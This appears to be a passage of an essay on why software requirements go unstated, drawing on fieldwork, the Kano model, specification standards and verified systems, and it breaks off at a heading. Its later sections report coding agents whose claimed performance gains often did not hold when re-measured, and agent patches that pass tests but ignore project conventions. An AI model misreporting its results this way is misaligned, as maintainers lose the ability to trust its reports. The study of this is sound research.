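Whole subjects went unmentioned at DNV, a company that inspects ships and certifies them as fit to sail. *Knowns and Unknowns* (Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues, 2023) describes how DNV set about replacing the program that its roughly 1,000 inspectors, known as surveyors, use to plan inspections, record defects and issue certificates. The developers took care over the requirements, holding a three-day workshop with 50 surveyors and testing new features with the same people every two or three months. The researchers interviewed nine developers, managers and surveyors, and spent more than 80 hours following surveyors through storage tanks, up crane towers and on long drives to remote ports.

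A few minutes after boarding a ship, one surveyor decided to check every lamp certified for use in explosive surroundings, and he went on to find numerous other faults. When the researchers asked why he had gone straight for the lamps, he mentioned his experience and things he had noticed on boarding, and called it a "gut feeling" that he did not think he could describe to developers. The researchers could still name some of the clues surveyors use, such as the freshness of the paint, the tidiness of the deck, and signs of stress in the captain and crew. Such a list wouldn't turn anyone into a surveyor, but a developer might learn from it that surveyors need to be able to change the order of their checks ten minutes after they arrive.

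The surveyors left other things unsaid because they thought them irrelevant. When they board a ship, they usually go straight to the bridge, where they chat with the captain over coffee and work out what they can inspect that day without getting in the way of the cargo. Everyone gathers around drawings and checklists, either printed or on the surveyor's screen. A crew that gets on with the surveyor will open hatches and clear gas from tanks for him. The surveyors saw all this as an informal part of the job that wouldn't interest developers, so the developers did not know that captains would also be looking at their program.

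DNV had also added a chat function, hoping to save the advice colleagues gave one another so that others could use it. Surveyors used it for simple matters but phoned a colleague about difficult ones, because the colleague can ask questions and the two can work out the problem in minutes.

An earlier change of system at DNV had removed the red marking that automatically identified new items on the surveyors' checklists. Surveyors then had to search through layers of menus to find out what was new. They knew most of the checklists by heart, so the new items were presumably what they most needed to see. They blamed the loss on developers who did not understand their work.

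Interviews alone would have given a misleading picture of the surveyors' work, because surveyors simplified it and left out details when they talked about it. On a ship, they could point to what was happening around them and explain more. For example, they often have to wait a few minutes while the crew measures gas in a tank, and they use the time to record defects. The program required so many taps that they took photographs or wrote notes by hand instead.

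Sporsem and colleagues list this as an unknown unknown, which seems wrong by the definitions in the table above. A surveyor who reaches for his camera because the menus are too slow surely knows what he is doing, even if he does not think of it as a requirement. They also use "known unknowns" differently from the table, so the same label can mean different things in different studies. They define known unknowns as things that users don't know, yet one of their examples is a developer who had never been on a tanker, and any surveyor could have described one to him.

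Sporsem and colleagues studied a single company, which helped pay for the research, and did not test whether longer or better interviews would have found the same things. They think a few days on board could have saved developers many hours, but they did not measure this. Surveyors and managers largely confirmed the findings at a later workshop. Sutcliffe and Sawyer (2013), in *Requirements Elicitation*, also see only "limited potential" in workshops for bringing out unknown knowns, though they say that what observers find is a matter of chance.

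Evidence from Sweden is broader but thinner. In *The State-of-Practice in Requirements Elicitation*, Palomares, Franch and colleagues (2021) asked 24 practitioners at 12 IT companies what difficulties they had in finding out requirements. Ten said that customers and other interested parties had trouble understanding or articulating their needs and priorities. One described unknown knowns. The people who wanted the system "took it for granted" that it would include certain things and never mentioned them, and some requirements were missing at the end.

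The problem may be more common than one case in 24. A developer finds out about an unstated requirement only if leaving it out causes trouble, and may then think the customer has changed his mind. Twelve of the 24 complained of changing needs, but interviews with developers can't establish how many of those needs the customers had held from the beginning.

Another practitioner had worked on moving a system to a new platform, where it was supposed to do the same as before. This requirement was short and clear, but nobody knew how the old system worked. The customers found out exactly what they wanted to change only when they saw in tests that the new system did not work as they expected.

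These accounts all come from practitioners, and some customers might say that nobody asked them. Only two of the 24 said that real end users had taken part directly.

### Features that nobody asks for

Market researchers have a theory about which requirements customers will leave out. In *Attractive Quality and Must-Be Quality*, Kano, Seraku and colleagues (1984) argued, against the prevailing view, that quality has more than one dimension. They sorted product features by how people react when a feature is present and when it is missing, and tested the idea by asking consumers about television sets and table clocks.

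*The Kano Model* (Sauerwein, Bailom and colleagues, 1996) explains three types of product feature using a survey of more than 1,500 ski customers. Free servicing of the edges is an *attractive* feature, because it pleases customers who get it but others don't miss it. Ease of turning is *one-dimensional*, so the easier the skis are to turn, the happier the skier. A good grip on hard snow is a *must-be* feature. Skiers are very unhappy if their skis slide, but they aren't especially pleased when the skis grip, because they expect that.

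According to this model, customers usually ask for the one-dimensional features. They don't expect attractive features and they take must-be features for granted, so they ask for neither. A list of customer requests may therefore omit the features whose absence would annoy them most.

The researchers identify must-be features by asking about each feature twice. They ask skiers how they would feel if the edges gripped well on hard snow, and how they would feel if the edges did not. Skiers can answer "I like it," "it must be that way," "I am neutral," "I can live with it" or "I dislike it." Grip is one-dimensional for a skier who likes good grip and dislikes poor grip. If he dislikes poor grip but answers "it must be that way" about good grip, it is a must-be feature for him.

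About half of the skiers put grip in the must-be class and a third in the one-dimensional class. Let *A*, *O* and *M* be the percentages who regard a feature as attractive, one-dimensional and must-be, and *I* the percentage who are indifferent to it. Two coefficients then summarise how much a feature matters when it is present and when it is absent:

satisfaction = (*A* + *O*) / (*A* + *O* + *M* + *I*) = (7 + 33) / 100 = 0.40

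dissatisfaction = −(*O* + *M*) / (*A* + *O* + *M* + *I*) = −(33 + 50) / 100 = −0.83

These numbers are for grip, which does little to please skiers when it is good but displeases them a lot when it is bad. The pattern is reversed for free servicing, which has coefficients of 0.89 for satisfaction and −0.25 for dissatisfaction.

The questionnaire measures how people feel about a feature after someone else has brought it up, not whether they would have mentioned it themselves, so the claim that customers keep quiet about must-be features is plausible but goes beyond these figures. The skiers did talk about grip. When researchers asked what problems they had with their skis, the most important for most of them was sliding on icy slopes. People may mention a must-be feature when it fails and forget about it while it works. The surveyors' red marks and CSV import in OpenRefine would both fit this.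 Sauerwein and colleagues accordingly recommend asking customers about their problems instead of their wishes.

They also found that expert skiers treat good grip as a must-be feature, while novices treat it as one-dimensional. If software users are similar, the most experienced requesters may leave out the most, because they take more for granted.

A developer fixing the TSV importer could use Kano's second question to ask a maintainer how he would feel if CSV files loaded differently after the fix. The maintainer would probably say at once that this must not happen, even if he would never have raised it himself. But the developer can ask only if he has already thought of CSV files.

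## Why are requirements about quality so often left implicit?

People often don't mention a program's speed or readability until something goes wrong. Engineers have argued for decades about how such quality requirements differ from other requirements.

### A disputed line

According to a common rule of thumb, functional requirements describe what a system does and non-functional requirements describe how it does it. *On Non-Functional Requirements* (Glinz, 2007) compared 13 textbooks, standards and other sources. Two did not define "non-functional requirement" at all. The definitions in the others differed on whether constraints, such as legal rules, belong in the category, and whether a non-functional requirement has to apply to the whole system. *An Investigation into the Notion of Non-Functional Requirements* (Mairiza, Zowghi and Nurmuliani) reviewed the literature and found no consensus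 either.

Glinz showed that rewording a requirement can change it from non-functional to functional. "The system shall prevent any unauthorized access to the customer data" is non-functional by every definition he collected, and it stays non-functional if someone adds a number, such as a chance of less than 1 in 100,000 that an intruder gets in. But if the sentence instead requires the database to admit only users with a valid name and password, it describes behaviour and becomes functional, although its purpose is still security.

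He therefore proposed classifying a requirement by why somebody stated it: to specify behaviour, to limit time or volume, to secure some other quality, or to restrict the solution in another way. By that test, all three sentences about customer data are security requirements. Their wording still determines how anyone can check them. A tester can try the password rule, and an analyst can at least attempt to estimate the probability, but nobody can directly verify the original sentence.

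Eckhardt, Vogelsang and Méndez Fernández (2016), in *Are "Non-functional" Requirements really Non-functional?*, examined what companies label as non-functional requirements. They studied 11 specifications from five companies, containing 1,841 requirements for products ranging from finance software to railway systems. The companies had labelled 346 of these requirements as non-functional or as concerning some quality. The researchers dropped 56 that were unclear or out of scope and split those that contained several demands, which gave them 530 requirements.

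About 75% of the 530 requirements described how the system behaves, and 52% described behaviour observable from outside. The remaining 25% concerned things like the programming language or the platform. More than a fifth of the 530 asked for a function. Eckhardt and colleagues concluded that engineers could handle many "non-functional" requirements like any others, and that the label can do harm because engineers usually test requirements that carry it less thoroughly.

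These percentages depend on judgement. In an earlier trial, independent raters agreed so little that the researchers revised their scheme, and two of them then classified everything together. They also ran into the wording problem Glinz described, and put "authenticate the user" and "contain an authentication component" in different classes.

The sample also contains only requirements that somebody wrote down. Maintainability, or how easily programmers can change a system later, accounted for just 24 of the 530. The companies may have cared little about it, or they may have expected it without saying so.

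### Softgoals

In 1992, John Mylopoulos, Lawrence Chung and Brian Nixon worked out a way to reason about non-functional requirements while designing a system, without formally defining them. A login page either accepts the right password or it doesn't, but designers never reach a point where a system is secure and the work is finished. Researchers now call a goal like security a *softgoal*. Designers try to *satisfice* it, the economist Herbert Simon's term for reaching a result that is good enough.

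A designer starts with a broad goal, such as a fast online shop, and breaks it into narrower ones, such as fast product pages and a fast checkout. She then lists measures that would help and marks which other goals each one helps or hurts. Finally, she judges whether each goal is satisfied well enough and records her reasons so that others can dispute them.

Chung and do Prado Leite later argued that the problems people want software to solve, such as slow processing, high cost and unhappy customers, are mostly about quality. If so, a client bothered by slow processing may ask for a new feature without mentioning the slowness.

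### "The page should load fast"

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks for this. A developer could turn it into a measurable statement:

*With 200 customers using the shop at once, 95% of product pages show the photograph, price and order button within 2 seconds, on a three-year-old mid-range phone with a 4G connection.*

The sentence specifies the load (200 customers), the percentile (95%), the latency (2 seconds) and the hardware. The percentile matters because averages can hide long waits. If 95 pages load in half a second and five take 30 seconds, the average is

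(95 × 0.5 + 5 × 30) / 100 = 1.98 seconds

An average limit of 2 seconds would allow this, even though one page in twenty takes half a minute. The sentence above would allow it too, because it doesn't limit the slowest 5%. If slow pages occur at random, a customer who opens ten pages has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of getting at least one. The developer could add that 99% of pages must load within 5 seconds, but that would still leave the slowest 1% without a limit.

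The statement leaves other things open too. It doesn't mention how many products the shop sells, what should happen when 2,000 customers arrive for a sale, or whether the order button has to work as soon as it appears. It also doesn't protect the qualities that a developer might sacrifice for speed:

| Measure | What it may harm |
|---|---|
| Store finished copies of pages | Customers may see yesterday's price |
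| Compress the photographs | Buyers can no longer judge the fabric |
| Skip a check on who may see a page | One client may see another client's discount |
| Combine several parts of the code into one | The next programmer may struggle to change it |
| Rent more servers | The monthly bill goes up |

The owner would immediately object to an outdated price, but he probably wouldn't think to ask for current prices when he asks for a faster page. The measurable version is still an improvement, because he and the developer can now argue about a 2-second target instead of what "fast" means.

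Speed is also an easy case because, as Glinz points out, people broadly agree to measure performance in units of time and volume. Other qualities, such as readability, have no agreed unit, so the people involved must first decide how to measure them.

Speed still causes trouble in practice. For example, the coding agent Devin opened a *pull request*, a proposed change to a project's code, to speed up a function in the scheduling program Cal.com. The function finds free appointments, and it took about 6 seconds with hundreds of date ranges. Devin reported cutting this to about 70 milliseconds and added a test with a limit of 2 seconds, which a maintainer suggested lowering to 1 second. The maintainers merged the change 1.1 hours after Devin proposed it, and nobody reported repeating the measurement.

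*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 1,262 performance fixes like this one among 71,677 pull requests by coding agents. Only 11% included a performance test or benchmark. The researchers reran 30 fixes that projects had merged. Eighteen improved performance as much as the agent had claimed, three improved it by less, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the program did with inputs that no test covered. The sample is small, and the researchers chose only fixes that changed a test, so the proportions may not hold for agents' performance fixes in general.

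### Reasons for silence

Most requests are about one part of a system, but qualities such as security usually concern all of it. If the shop's owner asks for gift vouchers, he is unlikely to add that the voucher page must be secure, quick, readable on a phone and easy to change next year. He would have to repeat the list with every request. Qualities also tend to be what Kano calls must-be features, which customers take for granted until they are missing.

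Companies shorten their lists of quality requirements by referring to other documents. In the specifications that Eckhardt and colleagues studied, 68 of the 530 requirements referred to a standard, such as a company style guide. A reference is quick to write, but the reader needs access to the standard and has to know what it requires.

Teams also have their own conventions. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) collected 823 mandatory rules from the documentation of 12 open-source Python projects, and only 12 of the rules had a close counterpart in another project. Some rules conflict. Django, a toolkit for building websites, requires an issue number in the note that accompanies each saved change, while Flask, a similar toolkit, forbids one, so a developer used to Django can break Flask's rules out of habit.

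These conventions are implicit in the request even though somebody has written them down elsewhere. A newcomer could read them, but an agent often doesn't look. Dang and colleagues gave agents the location of the rules and told them to read them before starting, yet the agents searched for them in only 28.9% of runs. (Agents are also poor at recovering conventions about naming and structure from the code itself.)

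Maintainers often stay silent even after someone has violated a requirement. Qi and colleagues found no stated reason in 61% of the rejections they studied. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) reports that maintainers closed most of the pull requests they had marked as AI slop (a dismissive term for careless machine-made work) without comment or review. They may have had too many to answer, but the contributor doesn't learn what was wrong with the patch.

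### Patches that pass the tests

A patch can do what the request asked and still be unacceptable to the people who have to maintain it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how often this happens with agents. Its *Research Update* (2025) describes an experiment in which an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of attempts, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

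METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's patches and judged none of them ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed all the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had inadequate documentation, three had problems with formatting or typing, and one still got the core function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair a patch that had passed, while the original tasks had taken maintainers an average of 1.3 hours.

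Four patches is a very small sample, and both projects have unusually high standards. METR had checked that the task descriptions were clear and required no private knowledge, so a careful newcomer could have found the expectations about documentation and formatting in the project.

In a larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three Python projects reviewed 296 agent-written patches without knowing who or what had written each one. The patches addressed 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to grade fixes for real software issues. Five models wrote the patches, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025.

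Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. On this scale, the models scored 24 points lower with maintainers than with the benchmark's tests. METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

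Unstated quality requirements explain only part of that difference. The maintainers rejected some patches for verbose code or for ignoring the project's standards, but they rejected others because they broke unrelated code or failed to fix the problem. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human developers normally revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the remaining quality problems. The change from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality, so newer models may well do better.

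The 68% baseline means that maintainers turned down almost a third of the patches their own projects had once accepted. They were working without the projects' usual automated checks, which may have made them more cautious. But standards probably also differ between maintainers or change over time, which would leave newcomers without a shared standard to look up.

Newer models have been tested on a stricter benchmark, which Cognition, the company that makes Devin, presents in *Introducing FrontierCode*. More than 20 open-source developers wrote its tasks and defined what "mergeable" means in the projects they maintain. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines hidden tests with a maintainer's *rubric*, a list of criteria for judging the work. On one subset, the June scores were 13.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, according to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor.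 Both models now have successors. The scores combine function with quality, so they don't show how many patches failed on quality alone.

*A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found that projects accepted performance changes less often than documentation changes from all five agents it covered. For Devin, the rates were 35% and 71%. But acceptance rates are an imperfect measure of quality, because projects also reject patches for unrelated reasons. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 306 rejected fixes and found that the most common reason was that the fix was no longer relevant, often because the pull request had sat inactive for a long time. Qi and colleagues found that acceptance depended heavily on how a project had treated the same agent's earlier work.

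### Turning qualities into tests

Many of these qualities can be stated precisely enough for a program to check. Eckhardt and colleagues estimated that the companies could have written system tests for about half of their "non-functional" requirements. If a project runs such tests on every patch, nobody has to remember to repeat the requirements they cover.

In *SWE-Gate*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned human reviewers' comments into tests. In one case, a contributor to Pydantic, a library that checks data, added a feature in a way that changed a public interface. A reviewer objected that this would break existing programs and suggested an extra parameter instead. The researchers built 303 repair tasks around review comments, each with one test that checks that the code works and a separate test that checks the reviewer's demand, such as keeping existing programs running.

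When GPT-5.5 received only the description of the bug, 54.6% of its working repairs also met the reviewer's demand. When the researchers added the demand to the instructions, the figure rose to 70.5%, so the share of working repairs that missed the demand fell by about a third. Each model tried each task only once per condition, so small differences mean little.

These results support automatic testing, but the tests existed only because a reviewer had already noticed and described a problem. He and colleagues had also discarded comments that were vague or only about documentation, naming or formatting, though maintainers reject patches over those issues too.

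Dang and colleagues ran into similar limits when they converted written rules into checks. Of the 1,759 rules they started with, 989 concerned something a program could inspect. They ended up with 823 checks after excluding advice and rules outside an agent's control. Human reviewers rejected about one in eight of the checks they sampled. According to these checks, agents violated 43.1% of the rules that applied to their work. Collecting the rules in one file raised compliance by less than nine percentage points.

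Readable, well-structured code is harder to capture in rules. Xue, Yuan and colleagues wrote 92 automatic rules for code quality in *SWE-NFI* (2026) and asked agents to improve existing code without changing what it did. The best agent preserved the checked behaviour in only 70% of its attempts. On rules about a program's logic, such as how deeply its conditions are nested, agents improved the average score by at most 1.3 points and human developers by 1.5. Projects had merged the developers' changes, so the small human gain suggests that the rules miss much of what made those changes worthwhile.

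Developers also often leave quality requirements untested. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites evidence that only 7–8% of the tests in open-source agent projects concern non-functional requirements, and most of those tests are about security. Performance is hard to test without a realistic workload, and testing how a system handles failures requires a way to cause them deliberately.

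A test can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests written for one specific change may reject other valid solutions. In the online shop, a test that required stored copies of pages would fail a developer who made pages just as fast another way. But a test that measured only loading time would pass stored copies even if they showed yesterday's prices. Someone has to decide how old a price may be, and the owner may not think about this until a customer complains.

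## What happened when software projects tried to specify everything?

The obvious way to keep a newcomer from breaking CSV import because of an unwritten rule is to write down every rule before work starts. For decades, companies and governments bought software this way, by specifying the whole system in advance, inviting bids, paying a contractor to build it and installing the result. The computer scientist Frederick Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, called the assumption behind this procedure "fundamentally wrong". Other engineers tried to make the procedure work by setting standards for what a specification had to contain.

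### What counts as complete

The best-known standard came from the IEEE, a professional association of engineers. Its *Recommended Practice for Software Requirements Specifications* (IEEE, 1998) calls a specification complete only if it covers every significant requirement and defines the software's response to "all realizable classes of input data in all realizable classes of situations". A file importer with ten on/off settings has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of settings, even before counting differences in the files' contents. Most settings don't affect one another, so a writer can cover most combinations together, but he has to know which settings interact.

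A person or machine must also be able to check, at reasonable cost, that the software meets each requirement. "Works well" and "good human interface" fail this test. If nobody can devise a check, the writer should revise the requirement or remove it. Removing "good human interface" makes the document tidier, but the customer still wants a good interface and may reject software that lacks one.

IEEE did not expect projects to specify everything at the start, when writers may be unable to define every screen format, for example. A specification that contains "to be determined" is incomplete, but writers may use the phrase if they explain why the answer is missing, who will supply it and by when. The standard also recommends prototypes, because a customer is more likely to react to a prototype than to a document. Its replacement, a joint standard with two international bodies, treats requirements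 work as something that teams repeat throughout a system's life (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2011).

David Parnas and Paul Clements proposed a different test in 1986. Parnas and Clements, in *A Rational Design Process*, call a requirements document complete if the customer would accept any product that satisfies every statement in it. They also want every statement to hold for all acceptable products, so that the document rules out nothing the customer would have liked. Let *W* be the set of products that fit the words and *A* the set the customer would accept. Completeness means *W* ⊆ *A*, the other condition means *A* ⊆ *W*, and an ideal document satisfies both:

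*W* = *A*

*Underspecification* means leaving out requirements that matter, so that several incompatible results fit the words. *W* then contains products outside *A*.

A tool that generates a controller from a formal specification can produce one that meets the specification but not its purpose. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) describes an arbiter, a component that grants two processes access to something they share. One controller that fits the specification grants access to whichever process asks. Another also fits, but it ignores requests and alternates between the two processes. A human engineer would be unlikely to build the second version because he knows what an arbiter is for, but the tool has only the specification. The paper concludes that nobody can formally define when a specification is complete, because that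 depends on what the user intends.

Careful readers can miss gaps too. In *Formal Modeling in a Commercial Setting*, researchers translated specifications for voice services at Nortel, a telecommunications company, into a formal model. They found errors that several inspections by Nortel's engineers had missed. For example, the description of a password check left out whether callers could interrupt the voice prompts. One error had reached the finished software, and testers had missed it because they worked from the same incomplete specification. Understanding the specifications and asking the engineers about them took as long as building the model.

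### Requirements that emerge during building

The engineers at Nortel could answer the questions once someone asked. But in 1982, William Swartout and Robert Balzer argued in *On the Inevitable Intertwining of Specification and Implementation* that some questions arise only when people work out how to build the system. The usual view is that a specification describes what a system should do, and developers decide how to do it afterwards.

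Their example is a machine that sorts packages. Each package slides down a branching set of chutes, and switches steer it towards the bin for its destination. The obvious specification is that every package should reach the right bin. But packages slide at different speeds, so one can catch up with another, and a switch cannot move while a package is passing through it. If two packages bound for different bins arrive close together, the machine has no time to change the switch and one of them goes the wrong way.

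No program can satisfy the original specification on this machine. Someone has to choose between holding packages back at the top, which slows the sorting, and accepting some errors, which means deciding what happens to misrouted packages. These are decisions about what the customer gets, and they arise from how the chutes and switches work.

An engineer who had built sorting machines before would probably have expected packages to bunch up. The example therefore suggests that the less familiar a system is, the more requirements its builders will discover while building it, but it doesn't prove that every project must discover its requirements this way.

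Brooks thought that clients, even with an engineer's help, could not specify a modern software product completely and correctly before they had tried some versions of it. They usually don't know which questions they need to answer. Even "make the new software work like our old manual system" is too simple, he wrote, because nobody wants exactly that.

His evidence was mainly experience. He reported dramatic results from having students start with a program that ran but did almost nothing and then add functions one at a time, but he gave no figures for a comparison group. He also named exceptions, such as programs that generate sorting software. These could work directly from a statement of the problem because a few parameters describe it, many solutions are known, and explicit rules exist for choosing among them.

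Software engineers use the abbreviation IKIWISI, "I'll know it when I see it", for clients who discover their requirements by looking at results. In *Risk reduction through prototyping*, a chapter of the textbook *Software Requirements*, a buyer says this when an analyst asks what she needs from a chemical tracking system. Boehm (2000), in *Requirements that handle IKIWISI, COTS, and rapid change*, contrasts this situation with "the good old days", when requirements came before design, cost estimates and programming.

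Writing a specification can itself reveal requirements. Berry and Wing (1984) suggested that writing a specification first and building a prototype first may both work mainly because the final program is then the developers' second careful pass through the problem. If so, developers who are handed a finished specification miss part of the benefit, because they didn't work through the problem themselves.

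### The understanding behind a program

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur thought that documents could never replace this understanding. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he describes two groups of programmers. Group A had written a good compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a computer. Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B received the annotated code, full documentation and extensive written discussion of the design, and could ask group A for advice.

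Group B sent its plans to group A for review. In several major cases, the plans made no use of facilities that were built into the existing compiler and discussed at length in its documentation. Group B instead proposed patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. Members of group A saw this at once and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure. Group B finished its compiler successfully. Other programmers later took it over without group A's help, and after about ten years their additions had made the original structure ineffective.

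Naur borrowed the word "theory" from Ryle for what group A had. A programmer with a theory of a program can do three things that, he argued, go beyond the documents:

- explain how the program's parts correspond to the activity in the world that it supports, and what it leaves out;
- justify why each part is the way it is;
- see how a new demand resembles something the program already does, and change the program accordingly.

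He thought nobody could reduce the last ability to rules. People recognise similarities between situations much as they recognise faces or tunes, without criteria they could write down.

Naur said that a program "dies" when the team that holds its theory breaks up. It may keep running and producing useful results, but nobody can respond intelligently to a request to change it. He called rebuilding the theory from documents alone "strictly impossible", yet he also described such attempts as costly and likely to produce a different theory, and advised new teams to discard the old code and solve the problem from scratch. It is easier to defend the milder claim that new programmers can form some understanding of an old program but can't be sure that it matches the one its builders had.

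In the compiler story, group A could put at least part of what it knew into words, because its members could explain what was wrong with a bad plan once they saw it. Collins calls this relational knowledge, which people can express a bit at a time. The documentation also described the facilities that group B overlooked, but group B didn't recognise that those pages applied to its problem, much as Ryle's chess player fails to see which maxim fits the position.

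The evidence is also limited to Naur's experience and first-hand reports from others. But group B's patches resemble agent-written patches that pass a project's tests without satisfying its maintainers.

*AfterVibe* (2026) tests a written specification by having a coding agent rebuild a change to a program from the specification alone. If the rebuilt code behaves wrongly, a language model rewrites the specification to fix the problem. A specification that passes conveys what the code should do, but the test doesn't check whether the next change would fit the design, which was Naur's concern.

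### Documents for a process that never happened

Parnas and Clements wrote that no project derives its software step by step from a finished statement of requirements. The people who commission software don't know exactly what they want and can't tell developers everything they know. Details that come up during the work invalidate earlier decisions. Even with all the facts, people can't keep them all in mind at once, and they make mistakes. The outside world changes before the work is done. Developers also bring favourite ideas to a project, or reuse software from another one to save money.

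They nevertheless recommended writing the documents that an ideal process would have produced, and correcting them whenever the team learned something. They called this "faking" a rational process and compared it to publishing a mathematical proof. A mathematician's first proof is often tortuous, but she publishes a polished version because her readers want to know why the theorem is true, not how she found it. The documents should also record which alternatives the designers rejected and why, so that maintainers can understand those decisions years later.

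That last recommendation addresses part of what Naur thought documents left out. Parnas and Clements thought many documents were bad because people wrote them at the end of a project. By then, programmers have worked on the system for so long that they take its major decisions for granted. They write down the small details they are afraid of forgetting, which helps colleagues who already know the system but confuses newcomers.

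Their best evidence is a 1978 software requirements document for the A-7E, a US Navy attack aircraft. Parnas and his co-authors considered the software's outputs the most important thing to specify. Tables gave the value of each output as a function of conditions outside the computer, and other sections covered timing, accuracy, likely changes and what to do when something went wrong. Years after the software entered service, testers still used the document to choose their tests, and engineers used it to describe what a change could and could not affect.

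The A-7E project shows that a detailed specification can stay useful for years. But the specification described an existing program in an aircraft that already flew, so much of the discovery that Swartout and Balzer wrote about had taken place before the project began.

### Evidence from ordinary projects

Curtis, Krasner and Iscoe (1988), in *A Field Study of the Software Design Process for Large Systems*, interviewed people from 17 large projects. The projects were mostly military and usually employed hundreds of people for five years or more, according to a summary on C2 Wiki, a discussion site for programmers. The researchers focused on three problems: few people knew much about the area the software was for, requirements changed and conflicted, and communication broke down. Designers needed descriptions of how people would use the system, but customers seldom passed these on to developers.

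These interviews show how problems arose on large projects but not how common they were. The NaPiRE ("Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering") surveys cover more companies. Palomares and colleagues report that one round covered 58 companies in Germany and another covered 228 companies in ten countries, with one respondent per company. In Austria and Brazil, incomplete or hidden requirements were among the problems respondents mentioned most. Across all ten countries, 109 of the 228 respondents (48%) put them among their most serious problems, according to a 2017 analysis by Daniel Méndez Fernández and colleagues.

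The survey has two weaknesses for this question. Respondents judged their own projects, and "incomplete or hidden" combines requirements nobody had thought of with requirements somebody knew but didn't mention. Other common complaints in Austria and Brazil, which give some idea of the causes, included a lack of time, changing goals, and requirements abstract enough to interpret in several ways.

A much more famous set of figures is less useful because it can't show how often specifications fail. In 1994 the Standish Group, a consultancy, reported in *CHAOS* that only 16% of software projects succeeded and that incomplete requirements were the most commonly cited reason why projects were cancelled. Magne Jørgensen and Kjetil Moløkken-Østvold pointed out in 2006 that Standish had asked executives to share stories of failure, and that the average cost overrun it reported, 189%, was far above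 the roughly 33% in other surveys. In 2010, Laurenz Eveleens and Chris Verhoef added that Standish defined success by how closely a project matched its original estimates of cost, time and functions, so a team could succeed by padding its estimates.

### Where near-complete specifications worked

Some projects came close to specifying everything that mattered to their developers. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a machine-checked proof that the roughly 8,700 lines of C code in seL4 do only what its formal specification allows. seL4 is a kernel, the central part of an operating system, which controls what other programs may do. Designing and writing it took a little over two person-years, and the proof took about 20, including work on tools that other projects could reuse.

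Even there, the specification was unfinished when the proof began. Klein and colleagues made some 300 changes to it during the first stage, about half because of mistakes in the design or its algorithms. The proof also assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a small amount of hand-written machine-level code worked correctly. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors.

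CompCert, a compiler for the C language, comes with a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves a program's meaning. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested it and other C compilers on large numbers of random programs. They found errors in every compiler, but CompCert's were in parts the proof did not cover. They found none in the proven parts after about six years of computer time.

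Charles Fishman's 1996 article *They Write the Right Stuff* describes the group that wrote the Space Shuttle's flight software, which was specified in detail but without a full mathematical proof. The specifications filled 40,000 pages for a program of 420,000 lines, or about one page for every ten lines of code. One change, which let the shuttle navigate by satellite, needed 2,500 pages of specifications. The last three versions before the article was published had one known error each. The group had 260 people and a budget of about $35 million a year.

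The people who wrote these specifications knew what the software was for, and its purpose changed slowly. A C compiler will still have to translate C in ten years. The software also had few enough connections to the outside world that they could all be listed. A compiler reads program text and writes machine code, whereas an office program has to suit the habits of everyone who uses it. Somebody was also willing to pay for years of careful work, because an error could kill people or undermine every other program on a computer.

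A proof still covers only what its authors wrote down. As Brooks pointed out, verification can establish that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification is right. The essay *tl;dr* explains the gap with a distinction between the machine, which runs the software, and the world, where people want something to happen. If *S* is the specification, *D* the assumptions about the world and *R* the requirement, developers need to show that

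*S* ∧ *D* ⇒ *R*

If *D* is false, the software can meet its specification and the requirement can still fail. In 1993, Lufthansa Flight 2904 ran off the end of a wet runway, killing two people and injuring 56. Its software was meant to allow reverse thrust, which helps a plane slow down, only when the plane was on the ground. The software detected this partly from how fast the wheels were turning. The wheels aquaplaned on the wet runway, so their speed was a poor guide to whether the plane had landed.

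### Four causes of failure

Cost keeps projects from specifying everything they could. The Shuttle group could afford a page of specification for every ten lines of code, but most companies can't, and they may do better to accept something imperfect. Brooks recalled that in 1960 the buyer of a $2 million computer felt able to spend another $250,000 on a custom payroll program. By 1986 the buyer of a $50,000 machine would change his payroll procedures, which buyers in 1960 had thought of as requirements, to suit a ready-made program.

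Spending more on a specification doesn't help much when the cause is *discovery during building*. Even if the owner of the sorting machine had paid for a longer document, he might not have learned about the bunched packages until someone considered the chutes. He needed an experienced engineer, a prototype or a trial run.

*Change* makes a correct specification wrong. A new law may alter what a payroll program has to do, or users who like a program may start using it for purposes its designers never considered. This differs from discovery because the specification was right when its authors finished it, though developers may not be able to tell the two apart in practice.

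Specifications also fail because not every reader understands them the same way. INCOSE, a professional body for systems engineers, asks that all intended audiences interpret a requirement in only one way, so its writer has to know who those audiences are. Group A's documentation was good enough for its own use, but group B had the same pages and didn't see how they applied. A few conversations with people who knew the compiler helped group B, and a longer document might have helped too.

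Agents affect some of these causes more than others. An agent that can build a working version in an hour makes discovery much faster, and one that can read a whole project makes existing documents easier to use, but agents can't prevent a law from changing.

### Five predictions for agents

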